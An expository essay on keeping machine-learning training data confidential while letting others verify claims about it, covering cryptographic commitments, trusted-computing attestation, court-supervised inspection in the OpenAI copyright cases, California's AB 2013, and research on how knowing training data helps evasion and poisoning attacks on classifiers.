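# Training data confidentiality: the defences that depend on it and the attestation that can preserve it

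## Training data, claims about it and the parties who check them

Training data confidentiality means that nobody outside an authorised group learns the contents of a machine-learning training set, or facts about it that its holder has not chosen to release. Holders may want it because the records describe patients or customers, or because a good collection is expensive and competitors would like to get it for free. Security can also depend on it, because attackers may evade a spam filter or malware classifier more easily if they know what data it was trained on.

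Regulators, customers and copyright owners want to know what data a model was trained on. A developer can simply state this, or can back that statement with an attestation, which is evidence that others can check. The methods for producing such evidence without handing over the data come partly from cryptography and partly from trusted computing, which studies how one computer can find out what software another is running.

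### From a training set to model weights

A training set is a collection of examples, such as X-ray images of hands labelled with each patient's age, or a very large body of text. The model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A large language model has billions. Training usually begins with random weights and works through the examples in small groups, called batches. For each batch, the training program compares the model's predictions with the right answers and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. A language model predicts the next word or word fragment of a text.

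Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, a system for certifying training runs, write one such step as

$$(\theta_{i+1}, s_{i+1}) = f(\theta_i, s_i, d_i)$$

where θ stands for the weights, d for the batch of data, s for the internal state of the optimiser (the part of the program that decides how far to move each weight) and f for the update rule. A run is a long chain of these steps. Developers routinely save copies of the weights along the way, called checkpoints.

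Every training batch affects the final weights, but the weights contain no list of the batches, so nobody can look up in a model file whether a certain record was used. The weights also do not work as a fingerprint of the data, because hardware noise ordinarily makes two runs over the same data end in slightly different weights (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023, *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*).

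### Five kinds of claim

It helps to sort what developers assert about training data into five kinds, because the evidence for one kind is often useless for another.

- Inclusion: the developer trained on a particular record. A developer might tell an auditor that a set of examples meant to make the model safer went into the run.
- Exclusion: the developer did not train on a particular record. Researchers who publish a test score make this claim, at least implicitly, about the test questions.
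- Distribution: the dataset as a whole has a given statistic. Half of the X-rays in it, say, show women's hands.
- Origin: this model is the result of training on this dataset. A seller may tell a buyer that a model came from one licensed image collection and nothing else.
- Procedure: the training followed a stated method. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a system, Confidential-PROFITT, for proving that a developer trained a decision tree under fairness constraints, with both the tree and the data kept hidden.

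Exclusion is harder to establish than inclusion, though Liu and Sharma's system offers a separate query for each. One matching record is enough to establish an inclusion claim, whereas an exclusion claim concerns every record in the set. An exclusion claim also depends on what counts as the same record. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) notes that cryptographic comparison works only on exact copies, so a small change of wording prevents a match even when the meaning is the same. A developer could thus truthfully attest that a newspaper article is absent from the data when the data contains a lightly edited copy of it. Liu and Sharma's system also lets the verifier search for fragments of a text, which should help with excerpts but do little for paraphrases.

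The statistic in a distributional claim is usually a ratio, which researchers call a distributional property. In *Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning*, Duddu, Das and colleagues (2024) studied test cases that included the share of women in a set of hand X-rays and the average number of links per paper in a citation network, so the property need not concern people. They studied such claims because the draft Algorithmic Accountability Act in the United States and the proposed text of the European Union's AI Act both called for training data that represent the population in question, but neither included a technical way to verify this.

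Other claims about training data depend on the origin claim, which is that the model was trained on a particular dataset. Suppose a developer proves that half the people in a dataset are women and then trains the model on a different dataset. The proof is valid but gives no information about the model's training data. *Machine Learning Property Attestations using TEEs* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) therefore requires anyone who attests a statistic of a dataset to also prove that the model was trained on it. Inclusion and exclusion claims need the same link. Proof that a record is in a dataset shows that it was used in training only if the developer trained on that dataset. To show that a record was not used, the developer must also prove that the model was trained on no other data.

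### Statements without proof

Developers mostly make these claims in model cards and datasheets. A model card briefly describes a model's intended use, known risks, training data and settings, and test results. A datasheet describes a dataset's sources, how it was cleaned and which population groups it includes. Companies such as Google and Hugging Face, which runs a public site for sharing models, have widely adopted these documents.

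The developer writes both documents and attaches no proof, so readers have to take them "at face value", according to *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025). The paper adds that model cards are often vaguer about training data than about intended use and evaluation. Hugging Face offers a partial remedy. A developer can submit a model, and the company computes certain measurements and signs the result. *Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) objects that this covers only what the certifier can compute for itself, which excludes how the model was trained and the make-up of any dataset that the developer may not show to the certifier.

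### Prover and verifier

The prover, usually the developer, makes a claim and produces the evidence for it. The verifier checks that evidence, and may be a regulator, a customer about to buy the model, or a publisher who suspects that the developer copied its books.

The prover and the verifier cannot simply trust each other. Choi and colleagues describe a prover who has trained on forbidden data and will report a different dataset if the chance of getting caught is low enough. An attestation method therefore needs soundness, the guarantee that the verifier accepts a false claim only with a small, stated probability. It must also let honest provers pass, and Choi and colleagues set separate limits for wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting a claim. Duddu and colleagues, in their work on distributional properties, assume a verifier who follows the agreed steps but wants to learn more about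 the data than the claim itself. Model cards keep the data from such a verifier but don't stop a prover from lying. Handing over the whole dataset reveals all of it to the verifier, who must still establish that the model was trained on it.

### Hashes, commitments and signatures

Most attestation methods rely on three cryptographic tools. A hash function turns any input, from a single word to a whole dataset, into a short string of fixed length. The common hash function SHA-256 produces 64 characters, which begin with 2cf24dba for the word "hello" and with 185f8db3 for "Hello" with a capital. The same input always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. The only known way to recover an input from its hash is to guess inputs and hash them until one matches.

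Sometimes, though, the record is easy to guess. If a hospital publishes the hash of a record containing only a patient's sex and age, an outsider can quickly hash all of the roughly 240 possible records and see which one matches. To prevent this, the hospital appends a long random number to the record before hashing it. The resulting hash is called a commitment, a short value that fixes the record without revealing it. If the hospital later reveals the record and the random number, anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches. The hospital cannot substitute another record, because it would have to find one with the same hash.

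A developer can commit to a whole dataset in this way, and Meiklejohn and colleagues propose doing so with a Merkle tree. The developer hashes every record, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single value remains, called the root, which it publishes. To show later that one record out of a million belongs to the set, the developer needs to supply only about twenty intermediate hashes, which the verifier combines with the record to recompute the root. A variation can show that a record is absent.

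A digital signature ties a statement to its author. The signer holds a private key and publishes a matching public one. Only the private key can produce the signature, anyone with the public key can check it, and changing one character of the statement makes the check fail. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) applies this to training claims. The developer signs a record that includes the dataset versions, the training code, the settings, the hardware and a hash of the finished model. A customer can then confirm that the record belongs to the exact file they downloaded.

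These tools establish what a developer said and when, but not whether it is true. A hospital can commit to an invented record and sign it. To check whether a claim is true, a verifier needs evidence about what a computer actually did. Even signing, a simple step, has been slow to spread. Fewer than 2% of the models on Hugging Face used the site's signing feature, according to studies that Meiklejohn and colleagues cite.

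### Remote attestation in trusted computing

Researchers in trusted computing worked on a similar problem in the early 2000s. A bank, for example, wants to know that a remote computer is running the right software before sending it confidential data. The bank can't rely on the computer's own report, because a compromised machine can report anything.

The solution, remote attestation, puts a small tamper-resistant chip into the machine, the Trusted Platform Module or TPM. Poritz, Schunter and colleagues (2004), in *Property Attestation*, set out the steps. When the machine starts, each piece of software hashes the next one before it hands over control, and sends the hash, called a measurement, to the chip. The chip does not just store it. It combines the new measurement with the value already in its register and hashes the two together:

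new register value = H(old register value, new measurement)

Software that runs later can therefore add to the record but cannot erase an entry from it. To request a report, a verifier sends a challenge, an unpredictable number. The chip signs the register values and the challenge with a key that it protects, and the machine returns the signed report with a log of what it loaded. The verifier checks the signature and compares the measurements with reference values, the hashes of known-good software. The challenge prevents an infected machine from reusing a report from before its infection.

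Attestation makes malicious software show up in the report, but it doesn't stop anyone from running it. Even the report can be relied on only if the chip and the first piece of code to run are sound. *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), the Internet Engineering Task Force's general architecture for remote attestation, separates the verifier from the "relying party", which acts on the result. The bank can therefore leave the comparison to a specialist and rely on the specialist's answer.

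### From configuration to property

Such a report lists everything the machine runs, and in 2004 two groups objected to that. Sadeghi and Stüble, in *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms*, feared it would lead to discrimination, because nobody can examine every operating system at every patch level, so a provider of films or banking services would accept a few mainstream configurations and shut out Linux. The full list would also help an attacker find the machine's weaknesses. Poritz and colleagues, at IBM, made much the same objections and stressed the burden on the verifier, who would have to know the acceptable hashes for every combination of components they might encounter.

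The verifier wants to know whether the machine has some property, such as strict isolation between programs. Sadeghi and Stüble proposed attesting the property instead of the configuration. A third party that both sides trust examines a configuration S and certifies that it provides property P. The machine then shows that its actual configuration matches a valid certificate for P, so the verifier learns that the machine has P but nothing else about S. In the simplest version, the chip compares the certificate with its measurements and signs only the property and the verifier's challenge. In another, the machine gives a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the verifier that the configuration matches a certificate without revealing anything else. Poritz and colleagues instead placed a trusted proxy between the machine and the verifier to translate measurements into properties.

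All these versions require the certifier to work out the properties of each configuration. Sadeghi and Stüble conceded that this is hard in practice, if not impossible, and their paper does not cover how to do it. The verifier no longer has to judge thousands of configurations, but it has to trust the certifier's judgement of them.

### Property attestation for machine learning

Duddu, Das and colleagues applied the idea to machine learning as ML property attestation. Here the prover wants to hide the training set instead of a configuration, and the verifier needs to know a property of that set, such as the share of women. This setting is easier in one respect, because judging whether an operating system is secure takes expertise, while anyone with access to the records can count the women in them. A program can also do the counting, and the prover can demonstrate that it ran correctly.

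Certifiers are still needed, because no calculation on a set of X-rays can show that the patients consented or that the images came from the hospital named in the datasheet. Duddu and colleagues' *Laminator* system attests model cards and datasheets from inside a trusted execution environment (an isolated part of a processor that can sign a statement of what it ran). It therefore relies on outside organisations to certify facts like consent and origin, and a verifier has to trust those organisations as well as the maker of the processor.

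A bank can challenge a computer while it is running, but a customer usually asks about a model after training is over. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026), which extends property attestation to large language models, therefore has another party request the evidence when the operation runs and keep it for whoever asks later. Another difficulty was the size of the data. The Pile, a text collection for training language models, takes up more than 800 gigabytes, and a program that cannot hold its data in protected memory has to measure each record as it reads it.

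## Why checking a claim about training data conflicts with keeping the data confidential

A developer who wants people to believe a claim about its training data could simply show them the data. That takes no cryptography and no special processor. The case for something more complicated rests on an argument with three premises:

1. A claim about training data is worth little unless someone other than the developer can check it.
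2. The direct way to check the claim is to look at the data.
3. Letting someone look at the data harms somebody.

If all three premises hold, a developer can make claims that others can check or keep its data confidential, but not both. In *PoT*, a proposal for proving to a government that a developer trained on lawful data, Sun and Zhang (2023) concede that the two goals look incompatible at first glance, but argue that zero-knowledge proofs can achieve both. The argument for a conflict must therefore fail somewhere. Its weakest premise is that a checker has to look at the data, though the other two also need qualifying.

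### What a checker needs to see

An unchecked claim about training data can still be credible. A company that publishes a false one risks its reputation and perhaps a lawsuit, and a developer's admission that it used pirated books is believable without an audit. Unchecked claims are less reliable when a false claim would benefit the developer and outsiders have little chance of exposing it, as is true of many claims about hidden training data. For example, a publisher who believes that the developer never used its articles won't sue, and a hospital that believes a set of X-rays is balanced may buy the model.

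An outside check is also useful when nobody suspects the developer of lying, because honest developers make mistakes. *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Policharla, 2024) gives the example of a model that sets health insurance terms in the United States, where the Affordable Care Act lets insurers consider only location, age, tobacco use, plan category and whether the plan covers dependants. A developer may leave race and gender out of the data and sincerely believe that its model complies, but the model can still discriminate by them, because household income, location, age and number of dependants often predict both.

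Reading the 800 gigabytes of the Pile at 250 words a minute, day and night, would take a person about a thousand years. In practice, a checker runs programs over the dataset, such as a search for a newspaper's articles or a count of the women, and reads the results. The checker needs a good reason to trust those results, but needs to see the records only where a person has to judge them, for example to decide whether an X-ray has the right age label or whether a passage paraphrases an article. Even seeing the records doesn't prove the origin claim.

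The harm from disclosing training data depends on who sees the data and why it was secret. Duddu and colleagues warn that revealing a training set "may not be legally or commercially viable", which covers both the privacy of the people in the data and the business value of the collection. Data may also be kept secret for security reasons.

### Privacy, trade secrets and security

The privacy interest belongs to the people described in the records. They take no part in the dispute between developer and verifier, and the developer cannot waive the interest for them. Every additional reader intrudes on their privacy, even an honest one, although showing the records to a dozen lawyers bound to secrecy does far less damage than posting them on a public website.

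The copyright litigation between news publishers and OpenAI shows how protecting people's privacy can get in the way of evidence. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million ChatGPT conversations, and the company replied that it knew of no court "ordering wholesale production of personal information at this scale", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Balks at Order to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*. The conversations were not training data, but the same objection applies to any dataset full of private messages. The publishers, who file jointly as the News Plaintiffs (2026), later complained that OpenAI had redacted the conversations so heavily that they were "unusable". The details removed to protect people may include some of the evidence.

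A developer's trade secrets must be kept from its competitors. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, makes this commercial case at length in *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), which it filed against a California disclosure law. It claims trade secrets in the sources of its datasets, their sizes and its methods for cleaning them. For example, it says any developer looking for legal text would think of the courts' own websites, but some may also use less obvious sources such as Justia or the Government Publishing Office, and a rival who learned of this could collect the same material. On this view, a developer can lose a trade secret without disclosing any records, because even a source's name or a dataset's size is valuable to a competitor.

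A developer who pays to license a news archive may have promised not to pass it on, and would then need the licensor's permission to show it to a verifier.

The security case for keeping a spam filter's or malware classifier's training data confidential depends on how much the data would help an attacker, which has to be tested on actual defences. Datasets of hazardous material raise a different problem. A developer that removes papers on nerve agents and dangerous pathogens from its training data may want credit for doing so. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, argues in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that removing certain data is probably the best safeguard against the misuse of models for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and that without transparency nobody can tell whether a developer has done it.

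The most direct way for a developer to prove that it removed dangerous files would be to show them to the checker. But those files have already been found and sorted for danger, so they could be more useful to a weapon-maker than the unsorted originals. Showing only the remaining data is safer, but the checker then needs a list of what to look for, and a good list is also a guide to the dangerous literature. A confidentiality agreement offers less protection here than it does for trade secrets, because a company can sue for damages over a leaked list of sources, but a court can't undo the spread of knowledge about how to produce a nerve agent.

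### A bank that suspects theft

In the hazardous-data case, the developer has the data that must stay confidential, but an accuser can also face this conflict. Sharma's (2026) master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training*, gives the example of a bank that suspects a financial technology company of training a model on stolen customer records. Proving this requires comparing the company's training data with the bank's records, so the bank must disclose its records. Sharma argues that this disclosure may itself violate Article 5 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law.

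The principles in Article 5 require an organisation, among other things, to collect personal data for a specified purpose, use no more than that purpose requires and keep it secure. The bank's customers supplied their incomes and debts to get credit, but the bank would be passing those details to outsiders to show that somebody else had misused them.

The bank could instead examine only the suspect model. Membership inference tries to work out from a model whether a given record was in its training data, but Sharma notes that the evidence it gives is only probabilistic. A watermark, which the bank hides in its data to recognise it later, works only if the bank planted it before the theft, and the thief may be able to remove it. A zero-knowledge proof that the company carried out its training correctly would not help on its own, because the company could have trained correctly on stolen records.

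The dilemma is real but somewhat less severe than it looks. The GDPR does not flatly forbid a bank to use personal data in a legal claim, and Sharma says only that disclosure "may" be a violation. The bank also needn't disclose all its records. If it gave a court-appointed expert 200 unusual ones and all of them appeared in the other company's data, few people would attribute that to chance. Removing names would further reduce the harm to customers, but rounding the balances and dates as well would remove the details that make a match convincing.

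Even a small sample has to be compared with the training data, which the accused company holds. Sharma proposes a cryptographic protocol in which the bank publishes a commitment to its records before training, the company commits to its training set, and an auditor checks for overlap without seeing the raw values of either. A company that stole the records has no reason to take part unless a court or regulator insists. It could also alter each record slightly before training to avoid an exact match. The protocol seems better suited to an honest company that wants to clear its name.

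### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act treats the public and the regulator differently. Since August 2025, companies that release general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have had to publish a summary of the content they trained on. The summary is meant to be comprehensive in scope rather than technically detailed, so that developers can protect their trade secrets. In the example in the Act's explanatory text, a developer names the main data collections and describes the other sources in prose.

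The final text of the Act kept the proposed duty to use representative training data for AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has postponed the duty to December 2, 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products already covered by their own safety rules. Regulators will be able to demand full access to a high-risk system's training data where their work requires it, and the Act obliges them to keep trade secrets confidential.

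The public summary is too coarse to show a newspaper whether a developer copied its articles, and the newspaper cannot check the data itself because only regulators have access to it.

The GDPR adds further limits when the records describe people. Showing a record to an auditor counts as processing it, so a hospital needs a lawful ground before it lets an auditor see its X-rays, and it may show no more than the audit requires. Deleting the names doesn't remove these limits if the auditor can still work out who the patients are. The hospital can still allow an audit, but handing over a whole dataset is hard to defend when a narrower check would answer the question. Better attestation methods could tighten this limit in practice, because a hospital that can prove the share of women in its data without showing any X-rays will struggle to argue that showing them is necessary.

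### California's AB 2013 and the xAI lawsuit

California relies on publication alone. Assembly Bill 2013, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires developers of generative AI that Californians can use to post a high-level summary of their training datasets. The law covers models released since 2022. The summary must address at least twelve topics. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), these include the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points (a range is enough for changing datasets), whether the data contains copyrighted material or personal information, whether the developer bought or licensed it, how the developer cleaned it, and when it was collected.

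California's law exempts models that serve only cybersecurity and integrity purposes, and models for aircraft operation or national defence. xAI takes the exemptions as a sign that California knows the training data summaries reveal valuable confidential information. The exemptions are at least consistent with the worry that disclosure could weaken a model used for security.

xAI sued on December 29, 2025. The next day it posted a short disclosure which, it said, revealed no trade secrets, and it argued that full compliance would. It made three constitutional claims: that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation, that it compels speech, and that it is too vague to follow. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case proceeds.

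He accepted that datasets could in principle be trade secrets, but xAI had mostly described the industry in general. It had not alleged that its own datasets were unique, or unusually large or small, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. He thought xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning on compelled speech, but an injunction requires a likelihood of winning. xAI weakened its vagueness claim by using the supposedly unclear word "dataset" throughout its own complaint, as PPC Land reports.

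The trade secret ruling put xAI in a position a little like the bank's, because xAI has to say something specific about a fact in its data to show that the fact is a valuable secret. Courts let a party file such details under seal, so that the judge sees them and the public does not. The ruling leaves xAI free to try again with a fuller record.

xAI appealed. California's attorney general told the appeals court in July that the law helps consumers choose between products and is therefore "classic commercial speech", which states have more freedom to regulate, according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The judges appeared sceptical of xAI at the hearing on November 18. Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reports that they cited recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and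 climate change. The court had published no decision by November 28, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

OpenAI and Anthropic have both posted training data summaries without going to court. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* (2026) sees this as a problem for xAI, which would have to explain why its situation is different. That is a fair point, but a summary general enough to reveal no secrets may also be too general to be of much use. Popular AI gives the example of an illustrator who wants to know whether xAI's model Grok was trained on one of her drawings. She may learn the name of a source and the period of collection, but the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works.

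The law also does not require proof that a summary is accurate. It leads developers to make more claims about their data without giving outsiders a way to check them. Mondaq notes that the law has no enforcement clause, so the attorney general would have to act under California's general unfair competition law.

### When secrecy protects the developer from its critics

Supporters of AB 2013 also answer the trade secret argument by saying that companies may be using secrecy to hide wrongdoing. CAIDP objects that xAI took personal data, commercial information and copyrighted works from other people and now claims them as its own property. The Knight Institute, a free-speech institute at Columbia University, argues in its appeals court brief that large technology companies act as gatekeepers of information the public needs (*xAI v. Bonta*, 2026). Two publishers and a group of authors have since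 filed three lawsuits alleging that the companies behind Grok pirated their books for training, according to Law360's *Grok Draws 3 Copyright Suits Over AI Training With Books*. These are allegations, but keeping a dataset confidential would hide the sort of fact they concern.

The OpenAI litigation offers some evidence that secrecy hides such things. The New York Times's brief quotes internal messages in which an OpenAI researcher told the company's president, Greg Brockman, about a "hack to get around nytimes paywall" and Brockman answered "ah nice", according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft director called AI scraping 'the largest theft of labor'* (2026). The brief includes only what one side chose to quote, and the underlying documents remain sealed or redacted, but the newspaper would probably never have learned of the messages without the lawsuit.

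Secrecy can also hide poor data. If a tenth of the X-rays used to train a medical model were labelled with the wrong patient age, the seller would have a reason not to show customers the data.

The reply is strong against a developer who wants to hide copying from the person whose work it copied. But it doesn't weaken the privacy of a patient in the same dataset, or the claims of an archive that licensed its material in good faith. A copyright owner who wants to know whether a developer used her book needs only an answer about that book and some assurance that the answer is true. The reply is therefore a better argument for making claims that outsiders can check than for publishing whole datasets.

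### Inspection under court supervision

The New York Times's lawsuit gave it closer access to OpenAI's training data than any public summary would have allowed. The newspaper sued in late 2023, and other publishers followed. In October 2024 the two sides agreed on rules for inspecting the data, and the judge approved them. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order Re* (2024) describes the rules in detail.

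OpenAI puts the data on a host computer and provides a secured laptop in a secure room, at its San Francisco offices or another location it chooses. The inspectors give five days' notice, sign a non-disclosure agreement, show photo identification and enter their names in a log. They may not bring in phones, cameras or drives. They can ask to use their own search software, but OpenAI must approve it. OpenAI's staff may watch from outside the room, but only to make sure nobody copies anything.

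The inspectors take notes on a separate computer. They may not copy training data into the notes, but they may record statistics such as the number of hits, file sizes and match scores. If they need an extract for a court filing, they save it in a special folder, and OpenAI has seven business days to produce it or object. Normally, then, only the results of computations on confidential data leave the room, along with a few records that both sides have argued over. An attestation is meant to provide much the same results without the need for an inspection room.

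Another court went further in *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a case brought by authors, and ordered OpenAI to produce a complete dataset known as English Colang. Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025) reports that the judge also sealed the dataset's size and technical specifications and had the parties agree on a confidential security protocol. xAI cites a protective order from this case as evidence that courts recognise trade secrets in training data. The order shows that a judge will protect such information during a lawsuit, but it does not establish whether every fact about every dataset deserves the same protection.

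Inspection seems to have protected the data reasonably well, but it has been a slow and expensive way to establish facts. In November 2024, OpenAI engineers erased the programs and search results that the publishers had stored on one of their two virtual machines, according to MediaPost's *AI Data Wipe*. The publishers had spent more than 150 hours on the work, Notebookcheck reports. OpenAI recovered most of the files but not the folder structure or file names, so the publishers could not use the recovered data to show where their articles appeared in the training sets. OpenAI disputed the publishers' account.

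A more serious dispute followed over whether OpenAI could search its training data. The publishers say that OpenAI told the court in September 2024 that it had no tools to search its training datasets efficiently, and that the court approved the inspection room on that understanding. In July 2026 the News Plaintiffs asked for sanctions, alleging that OpenAI could search the data all along, that it had already searched for their content, and that this came out only when a company witness testified for a second time in April 2026. Their motion followed at least fourteen earlier motions and eleven hearings. The allegation has not been established. Much of the supporting testimony is blacked out in the public version, and OpenAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*).

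OpenAI promised to provide the training data "that it locates after a reasonable search", and the inspectors see that data as OpenAI keeps it. Nothing in the inspection protocol ties those files to the weights of a particular model. The inspectors can find out what the files contain, but even if OpenAI did nothing wrong, they depend on the company and its fear of the judge for assurance that the files include everything the model learned from.

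Only parties to a lawsuit can use this route, and a lawsuit takes too long to help, for example, a hospital choosing between two diagnostic models. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, reports that as of early November 2026 the publishers, who assert rights in 10.8 million works, were still waiting for a ruling on whether the court can decide the case without a trial.

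### Auditors, penalties and open data

A developer could give an independent auditor the same access without waiting for a lawsuit. The auditor would sign a confidentiality agreement, read whatever seemed relevant and publish only a conclusion. People are good at noticing things that nobody told them to look for, such as a folder of X-rays from a hospital that never agreed to share them, whereas a cryptographic proof can establish only a claim specified in advance.

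Policharla objects that companies are reluctant to give anyone, even an auditor, unrestricted access to their models and data, and that auditors have typically been businesses that depend on the companies they audit for their income. A public inspector would remove this conflict of interest, but companies would still be reluctant to grant access. Whether the auditor is private or public, the customer has to trust a conclusion she can't check herself. The data could also leak from the auditor, a risk that may be acceptable for a list of sources but is harder to accept for a collection of weapons research.

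Penalties for false statements avoid this exposure, because nobody has to see the data until there is some reason for suspicion. But a penalty deters only in proportion to the chance of discovery. If a false claim saves a developer $50 million in licence fees and one such lie in twenty is discovered, the penalty has to exceed $1 billion to make lying unprofitable. Courts and legislatures can raise the penalty, but the main problem with hidden data is the low chance of discovery. In the publishers' account of the OpenAI case, about nineteen months passed between the disputed statement and the testimony that contradicted it, even with a judge, several law firms and access to the data. Penalties probably work best alongside some form of attestation, which raises the chance that a lie will be discovered.

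Publishing the dataset would make most of this unnecessary. Anyone could search it for their own work or count the women in it, as often as they liked and without relying on an auditor. This is probably the best answer for a model trained entirely on text that its developer may lawfully share, and if the developer is willing, neither privacy nor trade secrecy is a reason against it. The origin claim would still need evidence, but that evidence would be easier to produce because outsiders with enough computing power could repeat part of the training.

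Many developers cannot publish their training data. A hospital is not allowed to post its patients' X-rays, a licence may forbid republishing a news archive, and a malware classifier whose makers rely on secret training data would lose whatever protection the secrecy gave it. A developer could use only data it is free to publish, but that would exclude medical records, licensed books and much else, and might leave little to train a diagnostic model on.

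## What an attacker gains from knowing a defence's training data

The security case for keeping training data confidential concerns model-based defences, which are security measures that are trained models or work through one. Examples include a malware classifier, a filter that screens requests to a chatbot, and a test that shows who owns a model. Researchers who study backdoors (hidden behaviour that someone has put into a model during training) also use the term more narrowly, for methods that search for a backdoor by inspecting the finished model instead of its training data. The broader meaning is the relevant one for confidentiality.

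The argument for secrecy is that an attacker who knows a classifier's training data can work out where the classifier is likely to go wrong. This justifies withholding a dataset only if knowing the data makes the classifier easier to defeat, the developer can keep the data secret, and attackers cannot easily get a substitute. Experiments suggest that the data helps some attackers, but often less than other facts about the defence would, and that a usable substitute is often easy to get.

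### Evasion, poisoning and surrogate models

An attacker can defeat a classifier by evasion or by poisoning. Evasion means changing an input so that the classifier mislabels it, as when an attacker disguises malware as a harmless program. Poisoning means getting misleading examples into the training set so that the classifier later makes a mistake the attacker wants. The makers of malware classifiers can't easily prevent poisoning, because they have to collect programs from the outside world, including some that attackers wrote.

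Attackers usually have no copy of the classifier they want to fool, but they can train a surrogate model to imitate it and develop the attack on the surrogate. The attack transfers if it also works on the real classifier. Having the real training data should make transfer more likely, because a surrogate trained on that data would resemble the classifier more closely.

In *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018) separated four things an attacker may have: knowledge of the features a classifier uses (such as the permissions an Android app requests), knowledge of the learning algorithm, knowledge of the training examples, and the ability to change some of an input's features. They limited these one at a time and counted how often attacks still worked.

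| Attack | Full knowledge | Some or all training examples unknown | Some features unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion, handwritten digits | 80% | 18–19% | 3–7% |
| Poisoning, photographs | 70% | 62–69% | 63–71% |
| Poisoning, Android malware classifier | 50% | about 20–30% | 12% or less |

The result for handwritten digits probably overstates how much keeping the training images secret hinders an attacker. Attackers who knew 70% of the images succeeded 18% of the time, compared with 80% for attackers with full knowledge. But full knowledge included the classifier itself, while the other attackers had to train a surrogate, which would have differed from the real classifier even with identical training data. The drop therefore reflects both the missing 30% of the images and the missing weights. Suciu and colleagues also mention an earlier study in which more than 80% of attacks transferred,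 because the attacker had built a training set that brought the surrogate closer to its target.

Missing data made the attackers overconfident. Those with 70% of the images fooled their own surrogate 93% of the time, so they would have expected far more success than they got.

In the poisoning experiments, keeping the training examples secret made little difference for photographs but roughly halved the attack's success rate against the malware classifier. Suciu and colleagues suggest that secrecy helped there because a poisoned example works together with similar genuine examples in the training set, so it has less effect if the attacker builds it from an app the developer never used. Some records may therefore be more important to hide than others, but the researchers left identifying them to future work. Hiding features protected the malware classifier better than hiding examples did,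 and they concluded that secret training examples provide only "limited resilience".

### Whether attacks improve as more data is shared

Richards, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap*, tested evasion attacks in which the attacker shared 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the victim's training data. They always gave the attacker's surrogate model and the victim equally large training sets, because an attacker with less of the victim's data might otherwise have done worse just from having less data. Both models had the same design, and the attacker could not test inputs on the victim. They measured success by how far the victim's accuracy fell.

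If shared data helps, success should rise with the overlap. It did on two image collections with 100 categories each, where the correlation between overlap and success was 0.81 and 0.82 (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship). The correlation was only 0.32 on a collection of clothing pictures. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, it was −0.43, so attackers who shared more data tended to do worse. Richards and colleagues had no theory to explain this. When they modified the attack to depend less on guessing which categories the victim used, success rose with shared data as expected. However, they tried this mainly on the larger collections, so the CIFAR-10 result remains unexplained. The correlations also measure only how consistently success follows overlap, not how large the benefit is.

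The irregular results are a problem for attackers, who want to know their chances beforehand. Richards and colleagues give the example of a hospital that uses a model to judge pain from patients' faces. Someone who wants to fake pain to get drugs cannot practise on the model and does not know how the hospital grades pain. In the experiments, results varied more between runs when the attacker and the victim shared fewer categories. The hospital may therefore benefit from keeping its list of categories secret, even if others could collect similar pictures.

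Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2019), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, worked out mathematically when an attack carries over, and tested the analysis on models that shared no data. In their experiments with handwritten digits, the victim learned from 5,900 images and the surrogate from 5,900 different ones. For a small change to an input, their analysis gives the increase in the victim's error as approximately

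$$\Delta \ell \approx \varepsilon \times S \times R$$

where ε is the size of the change, S is how steeply the victim's error can rise as the input changes, and R is how well the surrogate predicts the direction in which it rises fastest. An attacker who has the victim model itself has an R of 1. If a surrogate has an R of 0.4, an attack prepared on it adds 40% as much error as a direct attack would.

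Knowing the training data can help an attacker raise R, but S depends only on the victim model. Demontis and colleagues found that, among models of the same type, simpler ones had a lower S and resisted evasion better. A developer can therefore reduce S by training a simpler model, without keeping the training data secret.

They also considered how much a surrogate's errors change when it is trained on a different sample of the same kind of data. If the errors change a lot, an attack prepared with one sample may fail against a model trained on another. Keeping the training data secret should therefore protect complex, unstable models more than simple ones, although complex models also tend to have a higher S.

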